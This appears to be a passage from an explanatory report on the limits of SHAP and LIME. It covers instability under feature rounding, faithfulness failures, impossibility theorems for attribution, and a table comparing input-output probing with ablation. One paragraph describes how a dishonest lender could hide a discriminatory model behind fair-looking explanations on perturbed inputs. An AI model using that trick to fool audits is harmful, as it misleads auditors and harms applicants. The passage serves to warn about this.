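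Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this variation by explaining a model's predictions for 120 people. The model used 200 decision trees to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Patel then replaced each person's age with the middle of its age band, using 3, 5 or 10 bands that were either equally wide or contained similar numbers of people. In all six conditions, SHAP's score for age changed by more than it did when Patel simply ran SHAP again. LIME's score did so in only two. In the other four, LIME's own randomness was enough to produce a change that someone might have attributed to the rounding.

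Rounding changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people, but between 45% and 94% had a large change in SHAP's score for age while their predicted class stayed the same. Some of this change is legitimate because the model received a different age. Rounding to three equally wide bands, for example, changed every age under about 41 to 29. The features' order of importance hardly changed, so the ranking seems safer to use than the exact scores. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP from run to run, but the two methods used different numbers of samples, so this doesn't compare them at equal computation.

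Stable explanations can still be unfaithful. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on groups of models that fit the same data about equally well. Both methods failed its faithfulness test 6% of the time on house prices, but on wine quality SHAP failed 26% of the time and LIME 20%. A good result on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that either method will be faithful on another.

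Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For fairly flexible models, methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model's behaviour, including how it behaves near a particular input. The result applies to any method whose scores add up to the change in the output from a baseline, and whose scores for a sum of two models equal the sum of the scores for each model.

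An example with one feature gives an idea of why. Suppose the baseline is x = 0, where the output is 0, and the actual input is x = 2, where the output is 1. The score for x has to be 1, whether the output near x = 2 is rising, flat or falling. An analyst could find out which by running the model at x = 2.1. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once someone has a definite question, running the model repeatedly can work better than a complex attribution method. Their result also applies to integrated gradients, which uses a model's internals, so it isn't a reason to prefer such methods.

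Deliberate deception is another risk. Patel cites a 2020 study by Slack and others in which an adversary could hide a biased model behind harmless-looking LIME and SHAP explanations. Both methods run the model on altered inputs that may not resemble real data. A dishonest lender could build a model that discriminates against real applicants but gives fair results on the altered inputs. Someone with access to the model's internals might find the part that distinguishes real applicants from altered inputs.

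### Which questions can each approach answer?

| Question | Using only inputs and outputs | Using pruning or ablation |
|---|---|---|
| What would have changed this decision? | Change the input and run the model again | Not directly |
| Which of two different kinds of model relies more on age? | Use the same data and measure for both | Difficult, because the models have no parts in common |
| Is there an input that never matters? | Only a sample of cases can be checked | Yes, if no connection leads from that input to the output |
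| Does the network compute something twice? | Can't tell | Delete the parts separately and then together |
| What must an engineer delete to remove an ability? | Can't tell | The search has to find every circuit that is sufficient for it |
| What will the model do with unusual inputs? | Only testing such inputs can tell | A circuit may suggest which inputs to test |

The two approaches work well together on the last question. The bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues found suggested that long lists would cause their model to make mistakes, and checking this required only the model's answers. Someone who didn't know about the circuit could have found the same problem by testing the model, but would first have had to think of trying long lists.
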